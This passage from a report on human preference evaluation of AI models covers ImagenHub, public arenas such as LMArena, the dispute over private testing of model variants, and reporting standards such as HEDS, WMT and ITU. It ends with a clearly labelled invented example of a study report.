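ReproHum's laboratories showed new raters the original outputs. An independent comparison usually has new prompts and questions as well as new raters, and often uses newer versions of the models. The first study may therefore still have been right about its own prompts and raters even if a different model wins. A second win for the same model supports the developers' claim more strongly than a repeat run could, because the result held after several conditions changed at once. These comparisons are especially useful for checking claims about image generators, which ReproHum didn't cover.

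### Published claims under one protocol

*ImagenHub* (Ku, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared about 30 image models on seven tasks, such as generating a picture from text or replacing an object in a photograph. The models' developers had tested them on different inputs, with different amounts of tuning and different questions, so nobody could compare the published results directly. Ku's team assembled 102 to 197 test cases for each task and ran every model on default or recommended settings, without special prompt wording.

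Three raters scored each model's images one at a time. Some came from Prolific and others from the research team itself. They gave each image 0, 0.5 or 1 for consistency with the request, and 0, 0.5 or 1 for visual quality. The overall score was

overall = √(consistency × quality)

An attractive picture that ignored the request therefore scored 0. The formula affected the ranking. The editing program Text2Live often returned the photograph unchanged, so it scored 0.82 for quality but only 0.02 for consistency. A plain average of the two scores would have put it ahead of a rival, CycleDiffusion, by 0.42 to 0.36, but under the team's formula it lost by 0.02 to 0.14.

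Ku and colleagues report that 83 per cent of the published claims they checked agreed with their own rankings. They discuss three exceptions:

| Published method | Result in ImagenHub | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|
| Pix2PixZero | 0.01, level with the lowest of eight text-guided editors | Its developers had tested only edits that swap one word for another |
| DreamEdit | 0.32, behind PhotoSwap with 0.36 | The two studies used different criteria |
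| UniControl | 0.23, level with ControlNet | The two studies probably used different standards and criteria |

Pix2PixZero may do well at swapping words but fail at other edits, in which case its developers' result was correct but narrower than it seemed. None of the three explanations involves the original raters being careless or too few.

The 83 per cent figure is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't list the claims it counts. Its discussion names nine papers that matched and three that didn't, which would be 75 per cent. It counts DiffEdit as a match but not Pix2PixZero, though both scored 0.01. Some of the claims also seem to have relied on automatic scores, so the figure isn't a success rate for human preference studies.

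The team wasn't entirely independent either, since some of its members had helped develop MagicBrush, SuTI and DreamEdit, three of the methods it tested. In four tasks, the test cases came partly or wholly from a paper that had introduced one of the competing methods, and in three of those tasks that method won. MagicBrush scored 0.47 for text-guided editing, far ahead of the next method's 0.27, but it had been trained on MagicBrush data and many of the test cases came from the same collection. SuTI's lead over DreamBooth was only 0.58 to 0.55, with standard deviations above 0.1. DreamEdit was the exception and lost on its own developers' test cases, so the team evidently didn't hide results that went against it.

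*Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* (2023), often called HEIM, compared 26 generators available by July 2023 on the same set of qualities, using both crowd workers' ratings and automatic scores. This new benchmark let readers see how a model did on qualities that its developers had not chosen to test, but it did not check published win rates.

The models in both studies are now old, and more recent outside comparisons tend to be smaller. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) reports a test in which 13 production professionals judged leading generators for Everypixel, a company that sells image generation. No model was best for everything, but GPT Image 2 did best on precise commercial work, and others suited fast drafts or controlled editing. GPT Image 2 also ranked above real photographs overall, but it had no statistically clear advantage when the professionals compared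 the two directly. An overall rank depends on results against all the other competitors, so it can suggest a win that the head-to-head votes don't support.

### How public arenas work

A public arena is an independent comparison that runs continuously. A visitor types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or calls a tie. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model. Image arenas work the same way, but with two pictures.

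The best-known public arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena, with separate rankings for text, images, video, web development and other uses. In 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs another image arena, which started with about 45,000 votes.

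Arenas avoid several problems with developers' own studies. The developer doesn't choose the raters, the prompts or the rival models, and can't stop collecting votes when its model is ahead. Arenas also have far more raters than any developer could afford to hire for a paper. These raters judge answers to their own requests, so they know what they wanted, unlike the contractors who judged InstructGPT's answers.

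But the voters are self-selected. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, describes them as a large community of model enthusiasts, who may have different preferences from an ordinary office worker. Petrova and colleagues knew who their participants were, so they could weight the votes to match census figures, which is hard to do with anonymous visitors. There is also only roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations, though not all conversations are comparisons.

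Readers of a ranking don't see the prompts, so they can't tell how many votes came from requests like their own. Voters don't have to read both answers carefully or check the facts. A developer's study can be better controlled in these respects. For *Imagen 3* (2024), Google collected 2,500 ratings for each pair of models on each question and prompt set. The 366,569 ratings came from 3,225 people, and a rater typically supplied about 2 per cent of the ratings in a study.

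Voters can sometimes identify a model even when its name is hidden. In August 2026 an unreleased image model appeared on Arena under the name "mona-lisa-1". Users found a watermark associated with OpenAI in its pictures and guessed that it was a new version of GPT Image, according to ETtoday's *OpenAI神秘模型現身Arena 代號「蒙娜麗莎」疑似GPT Image 2.5新版本* (2026). Anyone who recognises a model can vote based on who made it rather than on the quality of the picture. Researchers have also shown that people could deliberately distort a ranking with a small share of the votes, and have proposed defences such as requiring accounts and limiting how often someone can vote.

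### What the rankings showed in late 2026

The top models in the text ranking now have very similar scores. The table uses Arena's scores for 23 to 29 November 2026, as published in *AI大模型周榜* (2026) by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The win rates come from the Bradley–Terry formula applied to these scores.

| | Text | Web development |
|---|---|---|
| First place | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1527 ± 10 | Claude Fable 5.2, 1822 ± 15 |
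| Tenth place | Claude Opus 4.7, 1501 ± 4 | GPT 6.1 Sol, 1745 ± 9 |
| Thirtieth place | Claude Opus 4.8, 1482 | Mimo V2.6 Flash, 1637 ± 7 |
| Expected win rate, first against tenth | 53.7% | 60.9% |
| Expected win rate, first against thirtieth | 56.4% | 74.4% |

The model in thirtieth place on Arena's text ranking should still beat the leader in about 44 per cent of votes. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, was 7 points ahead of second place, well within the margin of error. The web development scores are much further apart, perhaps because a page that doesn't work is easy to notice, though the two rankings also include different models. Claude Fable 5.2 came first for web development and eighth for text, so "the best model on Arena" means little unless the developer says which ranking it refers to.

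Image rankings are also close, even with millions of votes. LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) drew on 3.8 million votes for 37 models as of 16 December 2025. OpenAI's leading model was clearly first, but the fifth-placed model could have ranked anywhere from fourth to tenth. In the art category on 29 November 2026, Arena (2026) had GPT-Image-2.5 in first place, 4 points ahead of a version of GPT-Image-2.6, which is equivalent to a win rate of 50.6 per cent.

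Agreement between arenas is more convincing than a narrow lead in one. 24/7 Wall St.'s *GPT Images 2.5 tops the image quality charts at the same price* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 took the top two places in the Artificial Analysis image arena when it was released in September 2026. The model led Arena's art category more than two months later. The two sites collect their votes separately, though they may attract similar enthusiasts.

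### Tencent's win rates beside a public ranking

Few developers publish win rates against rivals that appear alongside their model in a public ranking, but Tencent did so for HunyuanImage 3.0. The next table compares the model's probable win rates, converted from Tencent's "relative win rates", with the LMArena ranking of December 2025.

| Rival of HunyuanImage 3.0 | HunyuanImage's win rate in Tencent's study, 2025 | LMArena, 16 December 2025 |
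|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 51.3% | 3 points behind, or a win rate of about 49.6% |
| Seedream 4.0 | 50.6% | Rival not in the top nine |
| GPT-Image | 52.5% | Rival not in the top nine |

The LMArena comparison depends on inferring the identities of two entries from their makers and other details. The Tencent model in eighth place, with a score of 1152 ± 4, is almost certainly HunyuanImage 3.0, and the Google model in sixth place, with 1155 ± 3, is probably Nano Banana. OpenAI's model in first place seems to be newer than the one Tencent tested.

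HunyuanImage finished just ahead of Nano Banana in Tencent's study and just behind it in the public vote, but the results are compatible. With 1,000 votes and no ties, Tencent's 51.3 per cent would have a margin of error of about ±3 points, so its range includes the public figure of 49.6. Both sources support the developers' more cautious claim that HunyuanImage was comparable to the leading commercial models. If Seedream 4.0 and the older GPT-Image were still in the public ranking, both were below HunyuanImage, as in Tencent's study.

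This is only one developer's study. A model with a narrow lead can easily rank above or below its rival in an arena, so studies that report a large lead would be a better test of whether developers exaggerate.

### How few votes can change first place

In each ranking they tested, Huang and colleagues looked for a small set of votes whose removal would swap the top two. They found that removing two votes can change first place on Chatbot Arena.

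| Ranking | Votes or games | Number removed to change first place |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 |

The two leaders on Chatbot Arena were preview versions of GPT-4, though the paper is inconsistent about which was first. In the two decisive votes, one version lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The Bradley–Terry model gives a loss to such a weak opponent a very low probability, so it lowers a score more than a loss to a close rival would. Another language model rated both votes as unlike a typical user's preferences, so they may reflect careless clicks or unusual tastes.

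Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was steadier because experts judged carefully designed questions. That may have helped, but a larger gap between its top two models would have had the same effect. Basketball results don't depend on voters, yet they are at least as sensitive as those of most arenas, so sensitivity doesn't have to come from careless voting.

Random votes are a more realistic threat to a ranking than the loss of two particular votes. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which replacing a tenth of an arena's votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. When scores are as close as they were in the November 2026 text ranking, a five-place gap can be only 5 or 10 points.

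### The dispute over private testing

The most serious criticism of Chatbot Arena is that it let some companies choose which of their scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which examined data on about 2 million comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025, found that these companies could test several unreleased versions of a model under false names and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta had 27 such versions in the main arena shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those in the arena for questions about images. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete in the arena with those of the companies the paper criticises.

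Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical, because each score includes some luck. If the scores of N identical versions have a standard deviation of s, the highest will on average exceed the true score by

| Number of versions | Expected excess |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 s |
| 10 | 1.54 s |
| 27 | 2.0 s |
| 50 | 2.25 s |

With about 4,000 votes per version, a typical 95 per cent interval is ±10 points, so the standard error, s, is about 5 points. The highest-scoring of 27 identical versions would then score about 10 points too high by chance. Those 10 points raise the expected win rate against an equal rival only from 50 to 51.5 per cent, but they separated third place from ninth in the November 2026 text ranking.

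The researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model in the real arena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects much of the criticism. It says the scores of the identical copies had overlapping intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, since the interval for the 17-point difference is about ±30. But this doesn't answer the objection, because a company benefits from such noise if it can discard its lower score.

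LMArena has a stronger case on the size of the effect. The paper's simulations gave gains of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage and 50 points from testing 20 in another. Gains that large require the versions' scores to have standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, far more than chance alone produces with thousands of votes. LMArena says the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The table above gives roughly 14 points for that case, so LMArena's estimate is reasonable for versions of equal quality.

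Versions can also differ in quality, in which case the company has found a model that voters like better. LMArena considers this a good use of its site. It also argues that the excess due to luck disappears as people vote on the released model. New votes do shrink the excess, but the old votes keep some influence until the new ones greatly outnumber them. Basing the published score only on votes cast after the company chose which version to release would remove the bias at once.

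The two sides also disagree about fairness. LMArena says that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company may enter as many versions as the site can handle. It also says it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. *The Leaderboard Illusion* calls the practice undisclosed and finds that on some days a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34 per cent of comparisons, while Reka, a small company, never exceeded 3.3 per cent. LMArena replies that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

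One disagreement between the researchers and LMArena, over how much of the arena's data goes to open models, seems to be mostly about definitions. The researchers count 8.9 per cent as going to fully open-source models and 29.7 per cent to models that have downloadable weights but are otherwise less open. LMArena gives 40.9 per cent for "open models", close to the 38.6 per cent those two categories add up to.

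A company whose models appear more often also gets more prompts and votes to learn from. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture with 70 per cent arena data, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters. The result is still a reason to worry that companies could train for the arena. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also raises the concern that models may become specialised in the formats and subjects popular with arena visitors.

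The researchers asked LMArena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to let each company test no more than about three versions at a time. LMArena didn't agree to either. It promised to say more clearly which models it had retired, after the paper found that it had effectively removed 205 models but officially listed only 47. It also said that if a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived. A copy of the image ranking in OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026) shows that some scores were labeled "preliminary" by February 2026, but it doesn't show whether private testing was the reason.

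### Llama 4 and the version that people voted on

An arena score can also come from a model that the public can't use. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised the arena score of an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version that developers could download. *The Leaderboard Illusion* links to reports of the dispute over Maverick and warns that the ranked version of a model isn't guaranteed to match the available one. LMArena replied that its policy has always been to publish results only for publicly available models.

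The votes on the experimental version may have been sound, but they apply only to that version. Current rankings make this clearer by listing settings such as "High" or "Max" beside a model's name. A developer who cites an arena score should give the same details, because a reader who uses the default setting may get a different product from the one that won.

### Who pays for the rankings

Arena, once an academic project, now sells detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies, a business that had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). Neither article suggests that paying customers get better scores. But Arena now has a reason to please some of the companies it ranks,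 because they are also its customers, so outsiders have a reason to want its votes and its rules for private testing made public.

The company has also started to measure things that preference votes can miss, such as whether answers are factually correct and whether agents finish their tasks. Its agent ranking already uses several such measures, including how often users confirm that a task succeeded.

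## Standards proposed by different research communities

Preference studies in papers need the same openness as arenas, and several research communities have written standards for reporting or running them. Some only require a team to record its choices, while others specify details such as the brightness of the screen.

### Language generation: a datasheet and a plan

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) introduced a form, usually called HEDS, for recording the details of one human evaluation. Its five sections cover the paper and its resources, the systems, the design (including the outputs and raters), the criteria, and ethics. Many questions are multiple choice, with fairly strict definitions. For example, a team that took every tenth output cannot call its sample random. Researchers also have to state whether the raters included the authors or people they already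 knew, which Kunilovskaya and colleagues suspect many papers leave out. Another question covers statistical power, but the form sets no minimum for that or anything else.

*HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) revises the form after years of its use in documenting repeat runs. It splits up seven questions that each covered several things and adds two on whether raters agree with themselves when they judge the same output twice. A web tool now flags blank answers and exports the finished form as an appendix. For each criterion, researchers give the name and definition that raters saw, then match the criterion to one on a standard list, so two teams that both measured "fluency" can check whether they meant the same thing.

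Belz and Thomson would like researchers to complete the form before collecting any judgements, as part of a preregistration. This means posting the hypotheses, design and planned analysis on a public, time-stamped site, following that plan, and reporting any departures from it. A team that dropped inconvenient raters or stopped voting when the results favoured it would then have to report this or contradict its own plan.

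*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) notes that people use "preregistration" both for plans that reviewers have assessed and for plans that nobody has checked. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) favours review. Reviewers could then ask for more raters or a clearer question before the study begins, and they would judge the design without knowing which model won. The paper lists 20 questions for human evaluations, mostly from HEDS, including how the team will select outputs and process raters' answers.

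*ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is a position paper rather than a tested protocol, and it focuses on whether a study measures the right thing. The name stands for six "pillars": consistency, scoring criteria, differentiating, user experience, responsible, and scalability. The researchers, who worked at Amazon, want evaluation to draw on psychology and user experience research, partly because people can mistake a fluent answer for a true one. They also want test sets that can distinguish between strong models.

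### Machine translation: marking errors side by side

Translation researchers have tested their protocols more thoroughly than most, because the organisers of WMT, the yearly competition, need one that works for dozens of systems. They have tried several ways of rating a translation:

| Protocol | What the rater does |
|---|---|
| Direct Assessment | Gives each translation a single score |
| Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) | Marks each error, its severity and its category; for experts |
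| Error Span Annotation (ESA) | Marks each error as minor or major, then gives a score from 0 to 100 |
| Contrastive ESA | Does the same for several translations on one screen |

MQM gives the most detail, but choosing a category for every error takes time, so ESA leaves the categories out. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest version. Raters get a tutorial, a scale in steps of 5 points, and a description of what each range means. For instance, a score of 65 to 80 means the translation needs only light proofreading.

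To test the method, professional translators rated English-to-Japanese translations of 38 documents by nine machine systems and a human. Showing three translations at once instead of one reduced the average time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. It also reduced the average gap between two translators' scores for the same translation from 20 points to 17. Showing four was no better than showing three.

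The paper's introduction presents this 31 per cent saving as an improvement on standard ESA, but the 77.8 seconds came from the new form with one translation per screen. In a separate test, the new form took longer than standard ESA (167 seconds against 151), although the translators' scores were closer together. The paper also says the new form made the ranking more stable in that test, but it reports stability figures of 0.962 for the new form and 0.964 for standard ESA.

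The number of translations on the screen also changed the ranking. The human translation came fifth of ten when translators saw one at a time and third when they saw three or four. Perhaps the machines' mistakes are easier to notice beside a translation without them. However, some of the gaps were only about a point and could be due to chance.

In 2025, WMT could not afford to have people judge every entry. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) reports that the organisers used automatic scores to choose the systems for human evaluation, typically 18 per language pair. For 2026, they planned to have people judge practically every system, several at a time (WMT, 2026). *In the Blind* (2026) describes the published data as containing 102,060 rated items from 48 systems and 561,481 marked errors, none with a category. Only about a fifth of the segments had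 more than one annotation for the same system, so the organisers mostly spent their budget on covering more text rather than on repeated ratings.

WMT's organisers run the evaluation themselves, so competitors don't choose the raters, the question or the test documents. This is a stronger safeguard than any reporting form.

### Images, video and graphics

Otani and colleagues used their experiments on crowd workers to develop a fixed protocol for evaluating text-to-image models. It uses the same two five-point questions and three Master workers per picture as their main study. The instructions include examples, such as a cat that is next to a keyboard instead of sitting on it, which counts as a minor discrepancy. The team published its interface code, all the ratings, and a reporting template. The template consists of a table and a paragraph with blanks for details such as the number of captions,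 the number of raters, ratings per image, pay, and agreement between raters.

The template from Otani and colleagues has no line for confidence intervals, excluded raters or how researchers chose their prompts, although they recommend reporting significance and effect size. They admit that Master status exists only on Mechanical Turk and that its requirements are unclear. They also expect artwork to need other criteria, such as how likable a picture is.

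The later text-to-video protocol by Zhang and colleagues adds rater training and a dynamic component that skips some comparisons between models whose order is already fairly clear. The team reported that this component could cut costs by nearly half. Six of the researchers also helped annotate the data, which they disclose in their list of contributions.

In graphics, *Towards Better User Studies in Computer Graphics and Vision* (2022) criticises authors and reviewers for often treating user studies as an afterthought. It recommends methods from human–computer interaction, many of which are used well before the final comparison. For example, the developers of a photo editor could show people a rough concept, then watch them use a prototype and fix what confuses them. This would tell the developers much more about what to improve than a 60 per cent win rate at the end of the project.

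### Speech and broadcasting: rules for the room and the rater

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has published rules for listening and viewing tests for decades. Its Recommendation P.800 (1996) covers telephone speech. Listeners sit in a quiet room and rate clips from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The average is the mean opinion score, which Otani's team used as a model for its realism score. The listeners should be ordinary telephone users who don't work on speech quality and haven't taken part in a similar test recently.

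Because crowd workers don't listen in a controlled room, Recommendation P.808 requires them to pass tests of their hearing and equipment, complete a training task, and answer trap questions hidden among the real ones.

Recommendation BT.500, for television pictures, calls for at least 15 viewers, and a study with fewer should be labelled "informal". Viewers take eyesight and colour vision tests. The rules also cover viewing distance, screen brightness and room lighting, and limit a session to about half an hour. The first few pictures are for practice and don't count.

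BT.500 also has a precise rule for rejecting viewers. For each viewer, researchers count the scores that are unusually far above the average for that picture (P) and unusually far below it (Q). With N scores in total, they reject the viewer only if

(P + Q)/N > 0.05 and |P − Q|/(P + Q) < 0.3

The rule would exclude a viewer who gave 100 scores, three of them far too high and three far too low, but keep one who gave ten scores that were far too low and none too high. It therefore removes erratic viewers and keeps strict ones, which partly separates carelessness from taste.

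These recommendations are useful for generative models but need adapting. Engineers designed them mainly to measure how much a codec or transmission line damages a signal, and people tend to agree about visible damage. Fifteen viewers may be too few to measure a preference between two undamaged pictures in different styles.

### What the conference checklists cover

Most of these standards are voluntary, but two large conference communities, NeurIPS for machine learning and ACL for language processing, require authors to complete a checklist when they submit a paper. According to NeurIPS's template, papers without the checklist will be rejected, but authors may answer "no" to an item if they explain why.

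*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers on evaluation and sorts their complaints into 22 concerns. The ACL checklist at least partly covers eight of these, and the NeurIPS checklist six. For human evaluation, both cover raters' instructions and payment. By the review's count, neither has an item on whether raters had the right expertise, or on small samples and significance thresholds, so a paper can pass both with three raters and 30 prompts.

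The table compares the standards that give the most specific rules.

| | HEDS 3.0 | WMT, 2026 | ACL and NeurIPS checklists | Text-to-image protocol | ITU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | Recorded, no minimum | Usually one per translation | No item | Three per image | At least 15 viewers (BT.500) |
| Recruitment | Recorded, including any link to the authors | Mostly professional translators | Recorded (ACL) | Mechanical Turk Masters | Ordinary listeners or viewers |
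| Training | Recorded | Tutorial | No item | Instructions with examples | Practice items |
| Question wording | Recorded for each criterion | Fixed | Full instructions | Fixed | Fixed scales |
| Prompt or material selection | Recorded | By the organisers | No item for human studies | Established prompt sets | Demanding but not extreme material (BT.500) |
| Agreement | Between raters and with themselves | Measurable where ratings repeat | No item | Krippendorff's alpha | Outlier rule instead (BT.500) |
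| Intervals | Statistical power recorded | Not part of the rating protocol | Statistical uncertainty | Significance and effect size recommended | 95% (BT.500) |
| Data release | Link recorded | Annotations published | General items on data and code | Ratings and interface published | No general rule |
| Enforcement | By ReproNLP for its own participants | Organisers run the study | Required at submission | None | None, unless a contract demands it |

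### Where the standards disagree

WMT calls for expert raters, while the ITU excludes people who work on speech or picture quality. Expertise helps in translation because a mistranslation can read well, and catching it requires knowing both languages. In television, however, an engineer will notice faults that don't bother the audience. Non-experts are therefore better suited to testing a paper's claim that people prefer its model, and experts to testing a claim of greater accuracy.

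Researchers also disagree about whether everyone should use the same protocol. Otani and colleagues wanted scores that readers could compare across papers. A fixed protocol doesn't guarantee this, because scores also depend on the raters and on the other systems in the test. It can also keep researchers asking raters the wrong question. WMT avoids most of the comparison problem by putting all the systems into one study. For a single paper, it's usually better to choose a question that matches the claim and describe the method fully.

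HEDS and the checklists are mainly about disclosure, so a badly designed study can satisfy them. A team could have two friends judge 20 handpicked prompts and still fill out the forms honestly. The ITU and WMT have design rules that would prevent this. Such rules still need disclosure, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether a study followed them.

The standards also conflict on excluding raters. Otani and colleagues suggest filtering raters after the study according to how well they agree with the others. Thomson and Belz (2024), in *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems*, call it bad practice to decide how to exclude answers after seeing them. BT.500 also has raters removed afterwards, but by a formula set before the study starts. Removing raters who disagree is particularly risky in preference studies, because it will raise agreement even if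 those raters were careful and simply had different taste.

### Did the ACL checklist improve reporting?

Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested whether reporting improved after ACL introduced its checklist in 2022. They used an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before an event with the trend after it. They fitted this model to the reporting score of each annotation task, meaning the share of applicable details that the paper reports:

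score = a + b·t + c·P + d·P·t

Here t is the year minus 2022, and P is 0 before 2022 and 1 from then on. The old trend is a + b·t, c is the jump in 2022, and d is the change in the yearly rate of improvement. For example, if scores had risen by 0.02 a year and reached 0.40 in 2021, the old trend would predict 0.42 for 2022, so an actual score of 0.43 would be a jump of 0.01.

Scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021. They jumped modestly in 2022, but the team did not consider this evidence of a substantial immediate improvement. After that, scores rose more slowly than before, so they fell behind the projected trend.

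This doesn't show that the checklist failed or that it slowed progress. The projection is based on only four years of data, and a score that can't exceed 1 must eventually level off. There was no comparison group of similar conferences without a checklist. The before-and-after comparison also has no clear cutoff, because the ACL checklist was based on one NeurIPS introduced in 2021, and ACL's conferences were changing their reviewing system at about the same time. The published intervals may also be too narrow, because their calculation assumes that several tasks from one paper are independent.

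The team ruled out the possibility that scores flattened because model evaluations, which tend to be poorly documented, became more common after 2022. Scores for dataset building flattened too. The team also suggests that the checklist may have made conferences more alike, because ACL and NAACL ended up close to EMNLP, which had started with higher scores. This is weak evidence, since ACL and NAACL had begun catching up before 2022.

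The overall score includes many details that the checklist doesn't cover, so it could hide an effect on those it does. The team's counts for individual details allow a rough check:

| Detail reported | On the ACL checklist? | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessible guidelines | Yes | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Paid raters | Yes | 28.5% | 48.0% |
| Number of raters | No | 49.5% | 68.4% |
| Rater training | No | 12.9% | 21.0% |
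| Ratings per item | No | 68.9% | 63.2% |
| Filtering of poor answers | No | 28.1% | 23.9% |

Reporting of the two details on the checklist improved a lot, while reporting of two of the others got worse. But reporting of the number of raters improved about as much, even though the checklist has no item for it, and filtering may have become rarer because fewer teams used crowd workers. These before-and-after figures also include any improvement that was already under way. A better test would track reporting of both kinds of detail year by year to check whether the trends diverged after 2022.

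Thomson and colleagues surveyed 149 natural language processing and machine learning researchers in 2022 and the same number in 2024, and found that their views and experience of reproducibility seemed to be moving towards better practice. Such surveys can't show how carefully researchers run their studies.

### Costs, and what a script can do

Shimorina and Belz (2022) described the overhead of completing a detailed datasheet as substantial. Belz and Thomson argue that the overhead falls with each use and that the benefits far outweigh it, but they don't quantify either. A team already has much of the information, such as whom it hired and what it asked them. Improving a study's design takes more work than reporting it. For example, raising a study's power from 50 to 90 per cent requires about 2.7 times as many votes.

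Software can reduce the work and mistakes involved in human evaluation. *Pearmut* (2026), a tool for evaluating translations, lets a team start a contrastive ESA study with a short configuration file and three commands. Thomson and Belz propose scripting the whole experiment before it begins, from selecting outputs to running statistical tests. Researchers may still have to show outputs to raters by hand, but they would follow written steps.

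The scripts also allow a dummy run with invented answers. Thomson and Belz tried this on a planned study with 90 participants and 3,240 judgements. Random answers gave no significant difference between the systems (p = 0.64) and an alpha of 0.01, as they should. When every system always got the same fixed score, alpha was 1. If random answers repeatedly produce a winner, something is wrong with the script. A run with known answers would probably also have exposed the bug in one of ReproHum's first experiments, where a script counted three errors instead of four.

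Few teams share enough for others to reproduce their analysis. Thomson and Belz examined 20 papers whose teams had made an effort to provide their materials. Twelve included the raters' answers, but only four of those also included the code that turned the answers into results. In 13 of the 20 papers, readers could not tell whether the team had excluded any answers.

### A short report

Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that every study report at least how it recruited raters, the number of raters and items, the ratings per item, the raters' training, language skills, expertise and payment, the quality control, and access to the guidelines. The example below, from an invented study, covers that list and the main items in HEDS and Otani's template, and adds the interval and the treatment of ties.

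| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Claim | People prefer generator A's images to generator B's; main criterion: overall preference |
| Plan | Preregistration before the first judgement; no departures |
| Models | A 2.0 and B 3.1, default settings, no prompt rewriting |
| Prompts | 800 random requests from a public collection of users' prompts, none of them in A's training data |
| Images | One per model and prompt, no selection, seeds published |
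| Raters | 96 adults from Prolific in Britain and the United States, fluent in English, no special expertise, no connection to the authors |
| Training and pay | Written instructions and three practice pairs; $2 for about eight minutes |
| Question | "Which image would you rather receive for this request?" Left, right or no preference |
| Display | Same size, no model names, random sides |
| Judgements | 960, ten per rater: three on each of 80 random prompts, one on each of the other 720 |
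| Reason for this number | At least 90% power for a true win rate of 58% among decisive votes, with 20% ties and a design effect of 1.6 |
| Exclusions | Rule from the plan: remove and replace anyone who fails either of two attention checks. Four people failed; including their 40 votes would give a win rate of 56.0% |
| Agreement | 57% on the 80 prompts with three raters; Krippendorff's alpha 0.28 |
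| Result | 480 wins, 120 ties and 360 losses for A. Win rate 56.3%, with each tie as half a win; 95% interval 52.5% to 60.0%, from resampling raters and prompts |
| Data | Prompts, images, anonymous votes, instructions and analysis code, all public |
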